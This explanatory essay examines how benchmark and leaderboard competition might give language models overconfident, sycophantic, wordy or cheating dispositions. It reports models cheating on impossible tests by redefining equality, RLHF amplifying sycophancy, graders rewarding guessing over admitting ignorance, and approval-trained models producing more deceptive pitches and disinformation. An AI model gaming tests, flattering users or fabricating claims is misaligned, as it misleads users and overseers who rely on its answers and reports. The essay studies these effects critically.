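# Does Benchmark Competition Give Language Models Undesirable Dispositions?

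## How a benchmark score can reach a model's behaviour

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and, increasingly, software that carries out tasks on a computer. Their developers compete on public tests of ability and on measures of how much users like the answers. Few researchers doubt that this competition can inflate the scores. It is harder to tell whether it also changes how released models behave, by making them more overconfident, wordy, flattering or likely to cheat.

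### Benchmarks, leaderboards and post-training

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In SWE-bench, a common programming benchmark, the model receives a real bug report or change request from an open-source project and writes a patch, which the project's own test suite grades (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or user votes. On LM Arena, a closely watched leaderboard based on votes, a visitor enters a prompt, sees two models' answers side by side and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

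Machine learning benchmarks used to come with a fixed set of training data, so all developers prepared their models in the same way. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Incentives* that language model benchmarks typically supply only the test and leave the preparation to the developer. Much of that preparation happens in post-training, after the model has learned to predict text from a vast collection of writing. Post-training shapes how the model answers and acts, and the developer decides what the model practises and what earns it a reward.

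Benchmark-specific training is post-training aimed at a benchmark's task type or format. People in the field also call it benchmaxxing, or training on the test task. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from training on the test questions. A developer can produce thousands of new practice problems in a benchmark's style without using the real ones, and benchmark rules often do not forbid this. Chen and colleagues also think it need not involve wrongdoing, since an influential benchmark gives every competitor a reason to do it.

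### Who acts on scores

OpenAI and Anthropic include their SWE-bench Verified scores among the headline results in their release notes, according to Ganhotra, and the trade press has reported those scores as proof that a model is ready for business use. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench from which human reviewers tried to remove broken tasks. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 and withdrew its support in February 2026, partly because some tests rejected correct patches and partly because models might have learned the tasks in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but retracted the recommendation five months later, after its own audit found that about 30 per cent of the public tasks were broken. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

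Corporate buyers also use benchmarks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, surveyed 100 chief information officers for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They found that companies increasingly use external benchmarks such as LM Arena as a first filter, then run their own trials before choosing. There is less evidence about investors. Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, argues that vendors use benchmarks as marketing to raise their valuations, and that valuations do not drop when academics dispute the results, but he gives no figures for either claim.

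The people who decide what a company works on also look at rankings. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red", an order to drop lower priorities and concentrate on ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), the order came two weeks after Google released a model that outperformed OpenAI's best. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) quote the memo in their Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. Altman asked for "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback from ChatGPT's users, and gave an example of the aim: "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

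### Dispositions and how researchers measure them

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, including ones outside the test. Researchers measure overconfidence by comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right (the match between the two is called calibration), or by counting the wrong answers it gives where it could have said "I don't know". To measure verbosity, they compare the length of answers to the same prompts and check whether the extra words add anything. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. A common test asks the same question with and without a hint of the user's opinion, then records how often the answer shifts towards the hint. To measure cheating, researchers can set tasks that no honest attempt could pass.

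ImpossibleBench, which Reiter describes, works in this last way. One of its tests requires a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input, so a model can pass only by cheating, and some did so by redefining what "equals" means. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, cheated most often, in 76 per cent of cases. A figure like this shows that a model has a habit of cheating on one kind of task, but not how it acquired the habit.

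### Four routes from score to behaviour

The most direct route is to train the model on a reward that resembles the benchmark. In reinforcement learning, a large part of current post-training, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update to the model makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The task, the grading rubric and the software through which the model acts make up an environment. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* notes that the same environment can serve for both evaluation and training, so turning a benchmark into practice material may take little extra work. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder told Dwarkesh Patel that, from what he hears, all the companies have teams that build new environments. He thinks these teams take inspiration, perhaps inadvertently, from the public evaluations on which they want a new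 model to do well. He offered this as a likely explanation, not a documented one, of why models do better on tests than in real work.

Training can change a model's behaviour along with its skill because one grade applies to a whole attempt. In the simplest form of the method, Sutskever explained, a model may take thousands of steps before it reaches a solution. The grader scores only the solution, and that score becomes the training signal for every step. If attempts in a confident tone pass more often than attempts that admit doubt, the update strengthens the confident tone along with the good reasoning, because both receive the same grade. A trick that the grader wrongly accepts gets the same reinforcement as a real solution.

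Many qualities of an answer have no automatic grader. For these, developers often train a reward model on people's choices between answers, so that it predicts which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the score. This score can be very similar to a leaderboard's. Schechner and colleagues report that LM Arena works much like the side-by-side tests OpenAI runs on ChatGPT's users, and that feedback from users helped shape GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that became notorious for sycophancy in 2025.

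Developers also use scores to choose among training recipes and finished versions. No model learns anything from this selection. A team might produce ten variants of a model, run them all on the important benchmarks and keep the winner. If the variants differ in how readily they guess, and guessing helps the score, the winner will tend to be one that guesses more readily. If they all behave alike, the choice has no effect on behaviour. Choosing a recipe affects more models than choosing a version, because the team will train later models with it.

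Selection can inflate a score even when nobody has trained for the test. Each score depends partly on which questions the test happened to include, so the top score in a group is likely to be a lucky one, an effect known as the winner's curse. If ten versions of a model would each solve 70 per cent of all possible questions of some kind, and a benchmark contains 500 of those questions, chance gives each score a standard error of about two percentage points (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 500). If the ten errors are independent, the best score will on average be about three points too high. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the real overstatement smaller. According to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), halving the overstatement takes roughly four times as many tasks.

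Choosing what to release, and when, is also a form of selection. A company may have several finished versions, or one that it could improve with another month's work, and a rival's results can determine what users get. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI's executives hoped GPT-5.2, released during the code red, would give the company new momentum, and that they overruled employees who had asked for more time to improve it. The episode links the release date to rivalry, but it provides no evidence that a later GPT-5.2 would have flattered or cheated less.

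Once models are on sale, customers do the selecting. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier work as evidence of a correlation between leaderboard rank and commercial adoption, and newer data also suggest one. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) matched LM Arena ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which customers reach many companies' models. Models within 150 rating points of the leader handled 70 per cent of the matched text. This is a fairly wide band, since on the usual scale a model 150 points ahead of another wins about 70 per cent of their head-to-head votes. Customers' choices affect which dispositions most people meet and which companies can afford to train the next model, though they do not alter the models themselves.

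It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the ranking itself. Customers may find the good models on their own, and those models would also rank high. OpenRouter also carries only part of the world's traffic. Usage on it has become less concentrated. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers, a measure that weights each developer by its share of use, grew 2.7 times. That fits poorly with the idea that only first place pays.

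### Inflated scores, changed behaviour and competition as the cause

Much of this debate draws on two older observations about targets. Goodhart's law, from a 1975 article on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that later writers have broadened the law, perhaps so far that its meaning is ambiguous, and that Campbell's law arguably came first. The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave his law its best-known form in a 1970s essay on evaluating social programmes, where he wrote that the more a social indicator is used in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor.

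One of Campbell's examples concerns police departments under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solve. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. This made both the crime figures less accurate and the sentencing less just. With language models, the score can become less accurate without the behaviour getting worse, or the reverse.

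Take an invented model called Heron. Its developer tries two different kinds of further training, each starting from the original version.

| Version of Heron | Benchmark score | New tasks of the same kind | Unanswerable questions it answers anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| After practice on the benchmark's format | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| After training with no credit for "I don't know" | 70% | 70% | 50% |

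Heron learned only some quirks of the benchmark's tests from practising on the format. Its new score overstates its ability by 15 points, but people who use it for other work will notice no difference. The version in the bottom row has an accurate score of 70 per cent, as its results on the new tasks confirm, but a worse disposition. Its training rewarded correct answers and gave nothing for abstention, so it learned to guess, and it now guesses even when a question has no answer.

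The two claims therefore need different evidence. Score inflation is a rise in test scores larger than the rise in the ability the test is meant to measure. An audit test can reveal it. This is a second test of the same subject whose results have few or no consequences, like the new tasks in the table. If scores rise much more on the benchmark than on the audit test, the benchmark scores are inflated, and showing this doesn't require examining the model's dispositions.

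To show that optimizing a score changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to measure that behaviour outside the benchmark, before and after the optimization. Ideally they compare two copies of one model whose training differs only in the reward. Comparisons between released models are weaker evidence, because a company may change the training data, model size and standing instructions at the same time.

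Showing that competition is the cause also requires evidence that developers would have trained, chosen or released models differently without rivals. A company without competitors might still train on its users' ratings, which are cheap and plentiful, and end up with the same flattering model. Internal documents such as Altman's memo are useful evidence, as would be comparisons between companies or periods with more and less competitive pressure.

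LM Arena data provide some statistical evidence on how developers respond to rivals. Raman and colleagues followed 12 developers from March 2024 to September 2026 across categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each additional 10 points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next releases gained on average 4.8 points more in that category. This pattern could arise because companies watch their rivals and work on their own weak spots, but it could also arise if companies ignore leaderboards and weak spots are simply easier to improve. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that evaluation caused the gains. The categories also measure skill, so a model could close every gap without becoming more or less sycophantic.

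## What scoring rules and contests reward in theory

A developer can raise a model's score by making the model more capable, and sometimes by making it behave differently. Whether a change in behaviour raises the score depends on the scoring rule. Simple arithmetic shows that guessing more often raises it under the most common rule.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer. If a model's best answer has a 10 per cent chance of being right, giving it earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Even at 1 per cent, guessing scores higher on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that abstaining is never the best response under an all-or-nothing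 rule, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. The proof assumes little more than that at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering. This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, which means when

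p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold t, the confidence above which answering raises the expected score. The table gives t for four penalties, along with the expected score for answers of different reliability.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | 30% likely to be right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
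| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A benchmark can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving partial credit of t for abstaining, so that a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. A credit of 0.75 sets the same 75 per cent threshold as a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer. To do well under either version, a model has to judge its own reliability, which earns it nothing under the all-or-nothing rule.

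The all-or-nothing rule can produce a ranking that few users would choose. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2 per cent of the questions and got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini would have ranked higher if each error had subtracted even a tenth of a point.

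How much guessing raises a score depends on the question. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options, but only about once in 365 times when the question asks for someone's birthday. SimpleQA is closer to the birthday case. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would count, its accuracy rose by 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was right. A 5.8-point gain is still large for a developer in a close race.

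The rule rewards answering, and tone has little effect on the score. "Probably 7 March, but I'm not sure" earns the same point as "7 March" if the grader ignores the remark. The proof therefore better explains why a model might answer too often than why it might sound too certain.

The proof also does not explain where the wrong answers come from. Kalai and colleagues trace them to the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They show that a model's rate of false statements at that stage is at least roughly twice its error rate on an easier problem, telling valid statements from invalid ones. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the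 data contain no errors. Models at this stage also tend to be well calibrated. The preprint of the same work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The charts do not show whether benchmark scores contributed to the change.

### How popular benchmarks grade "I don't know"

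The guessing argument matters in practice only if influential benchmarks use the all-or-nothing rule. In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks behind four well-known leaderboards. Nine of the ten give no credit for abstaining. Those nine include tests of science (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH and Omni-MATH), programming (SWE-bench) and expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam).

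The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, an honest "I don't know" could easily score lower than a flawed answer. The rubric assigns 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors.

Using a language model as the grader can add an incentive to write long answers. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. A model trained against such a grader, or selected by its marks, could become wordier as well as more likely to guess.

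Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the all-or-nothing rule matters more in some than in others. IFEval, for example, tests whether a model can follow instructions such as avoiding commas, where "I don't know" would be an odd reply. One of the leaderboards draws from a wider collection of hundreds of tests, some of which reward abstention. In a test of social bias, the model reads about a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and has to say who probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. But such tests rarely appear in the headline rankings.

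Humanity's Last Exam publishes a calibration figure beside its accuracy ranking, but this is a poor substitute for rewarding abstention. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated zero confidence in each answer would be perfectly calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination benchmarks would help much, because a model that did well on them could still lose on all the others. They would rather change the main benchmarks to use open rubrics, in which each question states how errors and abstentions are scored. They tried this on four models, with encouraging results. Without such a statement, they write, models are "always in exam mode". The proof doesn't establish this last claim, because it shows only how best to respond to a test. A model could in principle learn to guess in exams and admit ignorance elsewhere, as many students do. Only experiments can show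 whether models that learn to guess on tests also guess in other settings.

### When approval rewards agreement

When people judge the answers, their preferences are the scoring rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward model, which is itself trained on such preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which RLHF makes a model more sycophantic.

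The analysis covers prompts in which the user holds a false belief and each possible answer either endorses or corrects it. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the model's original probability of giving each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimization, then rescales the results to sum to one. Sycophancy on a prompt therefore rises exactly when endorsing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones. When β is small, this reduces to comparing their average rewards.

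Suppose a model endorses the user's mistake in 30 per cent of its answers, and the reward model scores every endorsement 0.5 higher than every correction. At β = 1 the share of endorsements rises to 41 per cent, and at β = 4 to 76 per cent. If corrections score 0.5 higher instead, optimization at β = 4 reduces the share to 5 per cent. The same procedure can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on which kind of answer the reward model scores higher.

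The result also depends on how often the model endorses the mistake to begin with. A model that starts at 1 per cent would reach just 7 per cent at β = 4. Under strong optimization, a few flattering answers with exceptionally high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

The gap itself comes from the people who compare answers. Only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one can create it, and the strength of the preference matters as well as its direction, because Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds of the raters' choices. If raters prefer the endorsement by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, but the correction by 95 to 5 in the tenth, the average still favours correction.

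Raters might favour endorsement because it seems kinder, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If so, it would matter a great deal for competition on user approval, since LM Arena's voters and ChatGPT's users judge answers to their own prompts.

To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had a higher average reward on about 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When they sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained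 with full RLHF was more sycophantic across all the prompts than the model it started from.

These reward models may differ from the ones that leading companies use, so the 30 to 40 per cent is not an estimate for ChatGPT or its rivals. The theory also does not include competitors. Shapira and colleagues propose fixing the problem by subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would exactly cancel the gap. It is hard, however, to build a detector that reliably distinguishes endorsing a false belief from being tactful about it.

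### What picking the best version does to behaviour

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for picking the highest-scoring of several answers. A trait becomes more common if it is over-represented among the top-scoring answers. The same reasoning applies to a developer who picks among finished versions of a model.

Meta privately tested 27 model versions on LM Arena in the run-up to Llama 4. Even if 27 versions were equally good, their scores would differ, partly through luck and partly because they answer in different styles. If the scores followed a bell curve, the highest would on average be about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. If a trait such as readiness to flatter had a correlation of 0.3 with score across the versions, the top scorer would on average be 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean on that trait. For example, if the versions flattered in 20 per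 cent of test conversations on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer would be expected to flatter in 23 per cent.

This is an average over many such contests. With a correlation of only 0.3, the winner would flatter less than the average version in about one contest out of four. Adding versions increases the expected shift only slowly. The best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which raises the expected shift from 0.6 to 0.75. Repeating the contest could matter more. If a developer builds the next generation from the winner, and the new versions vary as much as the old ones did, the shifts add up, much as they do in animal breeding.

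Noise in the score weakens the effect. Suppose flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with the score each version would get from unlimited questions or votes. Measured scores also reflect luck. If luck accounts for half of their variance, flattery's correlation with them falls to 0.3 × √0.5, or about 0.21, and the shift falls to about 0.4. If luck accounts for 80 per cent, the shift is less than 0.3.

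The sign of the correlation matters more than its size. If the trait is uncorrelated with the score, selection doesn't change the trait on average, however many versions the developer tries. If the correlation is −0.3, the winner will tend to flatter less than average, by the same 0.6 standard deviations. A scoring rule that heavily penalizes errors could produce a negative correlation between reckless guessing and the score. The effect of selection therefore depends on what voters and graders reward, which can't be determined by mathematics alone.

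Noise inflates the winner's score, an effect known as the winner's curse. If the versions differ only by luck, the winner's score is too high even though the winner behaves no differently from the other versions.

Luck plays a large part at the top of real leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. The two leaders were tied at 79.2 per cent, a score estimated to be 0.9 percentage points too high. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the tasks at random and ranked the entries again, each leader came first only about 30 per cent of the time. Thirteen entries were too close to separate. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

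Across 14 benchmarks, the first-place score was overstated by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest overstatement was on a test with only 50 tasks. Buyers who treat the top entry as the best model are often relying on differences that would disappear with another set of questions.

### A contest over rank

When the leaders are this close, a small amount of benchmark-specific training can change the order. Chen and colleagues model the situation as a game. Each developer's rivals know the quality of its model, but the leaderboard's organizer does not. Each developer chooses how much effort to put into training for the benchmark, which costs money and raises its score with diminishing returns. It receives a prize that depends only on its rank. Chen and colleagues also assume that a better model scores higher for the same effort, and that its advantage does not shrink as the target score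 rises.

In such a game, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that no developer would want to change if the others kept theirs, and there may not be one. Suppose two developers compete for a first prize worth 10, with nothing for second place. The weaker one can take the lead with training that costs 2, so it does. The stronger one spends a little to win the lead back, and they keep outbidding each other until the weaker one would have to spend more than 10 and gives up. The stronger one is then paying for training it no longer needs, but once it cuts back, the weaker one can take the lead cheaply again.

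Chen and colleagues prove that if each developer commits to a definite level of effort, the only possible equilibrium is one in which nobody trains for the benchmark. This equilibrium exists only if, for every pair of neighbours in the ranking, overtaking takes at least as much effort as the higher rank is worth. The theorem does not rule out an equilibrium in which developers choose their effort at random.

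In this theory, any equilibrium that exists ranks the models by underlying quality. If a weaker model ranked above a stronger one, the stronger model's developer could reach the higher rank with no more effort than the weaker model's developer. If the rank is worth that effort to the weaker model's developer, it is worth it to the stronger one's too, so the stronger model would overtake. But the leaderboard may never settle, in which case its order at any moment reflects who trained for the test most recently.

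How rewards are divided among ranks affects how hard developers compete. If only first place is rewarded, the only incentive is to come first. If rewards decline gently from one rank to the next, overtaking a neighbour brings little and fewer developers will try. Close scores encourage competition because they make overtaking easy. Scores are close both on benchmarks that nearly all leading models have mastered and on very hard ones where all models do badly.

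Chen and colleagues recommend a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the organizer trains every submitted model on the same data for the benchmark's task before scoring it. Because extra training brings diminishing returns, a developer gains little from having already trained on the task, and improving further takes much more training. They tested this by training five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns. Without common tuning, one model needed only 18 additional training steps to overtake the model ranked just above it. After 3,000 steps of common tuning, overtaking it would take at least 384,668 additional steps.

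The second figure comes from curves that Chen and colleagues fitted to runs of about 3,000 steps. It extrapolates more than a hundredfold, so its direction is more trustworthy than its exact value. The models also came from a single family, in which size is a reasonable stand-in for quality. The organizer of a public leaderboard would need computing power for every entry and the developer's cooperation for models whose weights are secret.

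The game models effort, scores and ranks, but not dispositions. In the game, training for the benchmark only raises the score and costs money. In reality, it might teach a language model to bluff, or it might teach only the answer format, and the theory is compatible with both. Tune-before-test would not remove the incentive to guess. If a benchmark gives no credit for "I don't know", a model that guesses will still outrank an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. The tuning that every model receives before the test might even teach guessing, though only to the tested copy, not the one users receive.

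### Effort on what nobody measures

Developers competing for rank use staff and computing power that could have gone to other work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of this problem. In one of its examples, a teacher is responsible for both basic skills and higher-order thinking, but tests measure only basic skills. If the school pays for test results, the teacher may neglect higher-order thinking.

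The answer depends on how the two tasks interact. Let C₁₂ stand for the effect of more work on one task on the cost of an extra unit of work on the other. It is positive if the tasks compete for the same hours and energy. Let C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it. When the pay for the measured task goes up by one small unit, effort on the unmeasured task changes by

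−C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²).

The denominator is always positive in the model, so if the tasks compete, paying more for test results reduces work on thinking skills. If the tasks support each other, C₁₂ is negative and paying more for test results increases work on both.

In the extreme case, the worker finds an hour on either task equally burdensome, so any bonus for the measured task draws all effort away from the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality. This result depends on their assumption that people will do some work without a bonus.

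By this reasoning, an AI company will give candour or calibration less attention whenever work on them competes with work on the scores. Neglect has a weaker effect than the all-or-nothing rule, which actively favours guessing. It leaves a disposition roughly where it was or lets it drift. The two kinds of work may also support each other. A model that learns to notice its own mistakes could become both more accurate and better calibrated, in which case pressure to raise scores would improve a disposition that nobody measures.

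The economists' remedies are hard to apply to language models. Nobody in the AI market can impose a fixed fee, because the rewards for ranking high come from customers, investors and the press. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the measured tasks to one worker and the unmeasured tasks to another. A company can set up a separate team for its model's character, but both teams change the same model, so one may undo the other's work.

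The obvious alternative is to measure more. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this can work when a benchmark's organizer does not know every task that matters. The paper proves that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome for society, because a developer has no reason to work on anything outside the set. If the organizer draws the tasks at random and keeps them private, the developer does best by training for everything it believes might come up, which can include tasks the organizer has never thought of. In principle, a developer might prepare for a hidden test of flattery even if none existed.

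The uncertainty shrinks, however, because each round reveals some of the tasks. Truong and colleagues derive an upper limit on the loss to society that grows with m/(m + F), where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and F is the number of tasks that exist. If 100 tasks exist and each round reveals 10, the limit reaches half its maximum after ten rounds. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows this growth but makes each score noisier, which brings back the winner's curse. An organizer can avoid this trade-off only by continually finding new tasks that matter.

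### When competition would serve users

None of these results shows that competition must make models worse, and *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which it protects users, even if every company's aims differ from theirs. In one version of its model, a user tries all the available AI systems, learns how useful each one is to her, and then relies on the best. The main condition is that some weighted mix of the companies' aims comes close to her own.

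Their example is a doctor who consults several medical models, each of which leans towards its sponsor's drugs. Since every drug has a single maker, the biases cancel when averaged, leaving the aim of treating patients well. Suppose all the models served the doctor badly. A more honest model would serve her better, and because her interests match the average of the companies' aims, at least one company would also prefer that outcome. That company could offer the honest model, and she would choose it.

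Leaderboard competition departs from these conditions in several ways. In the theory, the user chooses by true usefulness, whereas voters on LM Arena choose the answer they like better after reading two. The theory also assumes that companies care about what the user ends up doing, such as which drug she prescribes, and not about rank for its own sake. Biases cancel only if they point in different directions. Collina and colleagues find in experiments that a mix of many models' judgements matches human opinions better than any single model does, which suggests that many biases do differ. Sycophancy and guessing may be exceptions. If all companies train on the votes of people who enjoy agreement, or on benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know", their models will share a bias that the user cannot avoid by switching between them.

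## Experiments that train models to win approval

In theory, training on approval can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on what the judges prefer. Researchers have tested this by training language models to give answers that simulated or human judges prefer, then measuring behaviour the judges were not asked to score. Most of these experiments use small models with downloadable weights, because outsiders can retrain them.

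### Writing for simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about eight billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to win over the audience but stay faithful to the source.

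For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Twenty people simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read both, wrote their thoughts and picked one. El and Zou trained the model on these reactions in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the message the majority preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. Each trained model then competed against its original version on 1,024 new items.

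El and Zou measured misbehaviour by having a larger model, GPT-4o, answer a yes-or-no question about each message. For sales, the question used wording from US consumer law on unfair and deceptive practices. For disinformation, the question was whether the text introduced numbers missing from the source. Other questions covered populist phrases such as "take back" and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts.

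The abstract reports that sales rose 6.3 per cent while deceptive marketing rose 14.0 per cent. It also reports that votes rose 4.9 per cent alongside 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric, and that engagement rose 7.5 per cent alongside 188.6 per cent more disinformation.

The gains and the increases in misbehaviour are in different units. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3 per cent" means that the trained model won 56.3 per cent of its contests with the original. The increases in misbehaviour are relative changes, mostly from low starting rates. In relative terms, going from 50 to 56.3 per cent is a rise of about 12.5 per cent, close to the 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. For sales, the difference in units therefore explains most of the disproportion that El and Zou see between the increases in misbehaviour and the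 gains.

The sales and election pairs also combine figures from different training runs. The table keeps each gain with the cost from the same run.

| Task, model and training method | Wins against original | Misbehaviour measured | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
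| Sales, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

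The sales run with the largest gain had a 5.7 per cent rise in misrepresentation, less than half the figure in the abstract. In the elections, however, the model that gained 4.9 points had a slightly larger rise in disinformation than the abstract gives, so the mixing does not always exaggerate the harm.

Some of these changes involve very few messages. The 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from about 23 pitches to about 27, out of 1,024. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and in two runs the rate was 2.54 per cent both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other run. The election evidence is somewhat stronger. Llama's increase from about 52 speeches to 66 could be chance, but the rate rose for both models under both training methods. Qwen's social media result is much stronger. Posts with unsupported numbers rose from about 17 to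 about 49, and the three checks hardly differed.

Two results do not fit the idea that models gain approval by giving up accuracy. Llama's social media posts won more likes after training and contained fewer unsupported numbers. Qwen barely improved at selling, yet GPT-4o flagged about 15 of its pitches, up from 9. If that increase is real, further training on its own writing may have made Qwen less accurate, regardless of what the audience preferred. Training another copy on randomly picked messages would test this, but the experiment had no such control group.

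The definition of disinformation is also narrow. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the figure as 80. The check would flag this error, but it would equally flag a correct figure that the model had learned from another source. Populist language need not be false. When people labelled 20 messages for each type of misbehaviour, they agreed with GPT-4o on 18 for every type except unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16.

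The results depend on the audience too. The original 20 personas included film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined by age, sex, education, income, and city or country residence. The trained models again beat their original versions, but misbehaviour fell in seven of 20 comparisons, up from two with the first audience. Populism still rose by an average of 19.3 per cent and misrepresentation by 18.0 per cent. On average, election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7 per cent.

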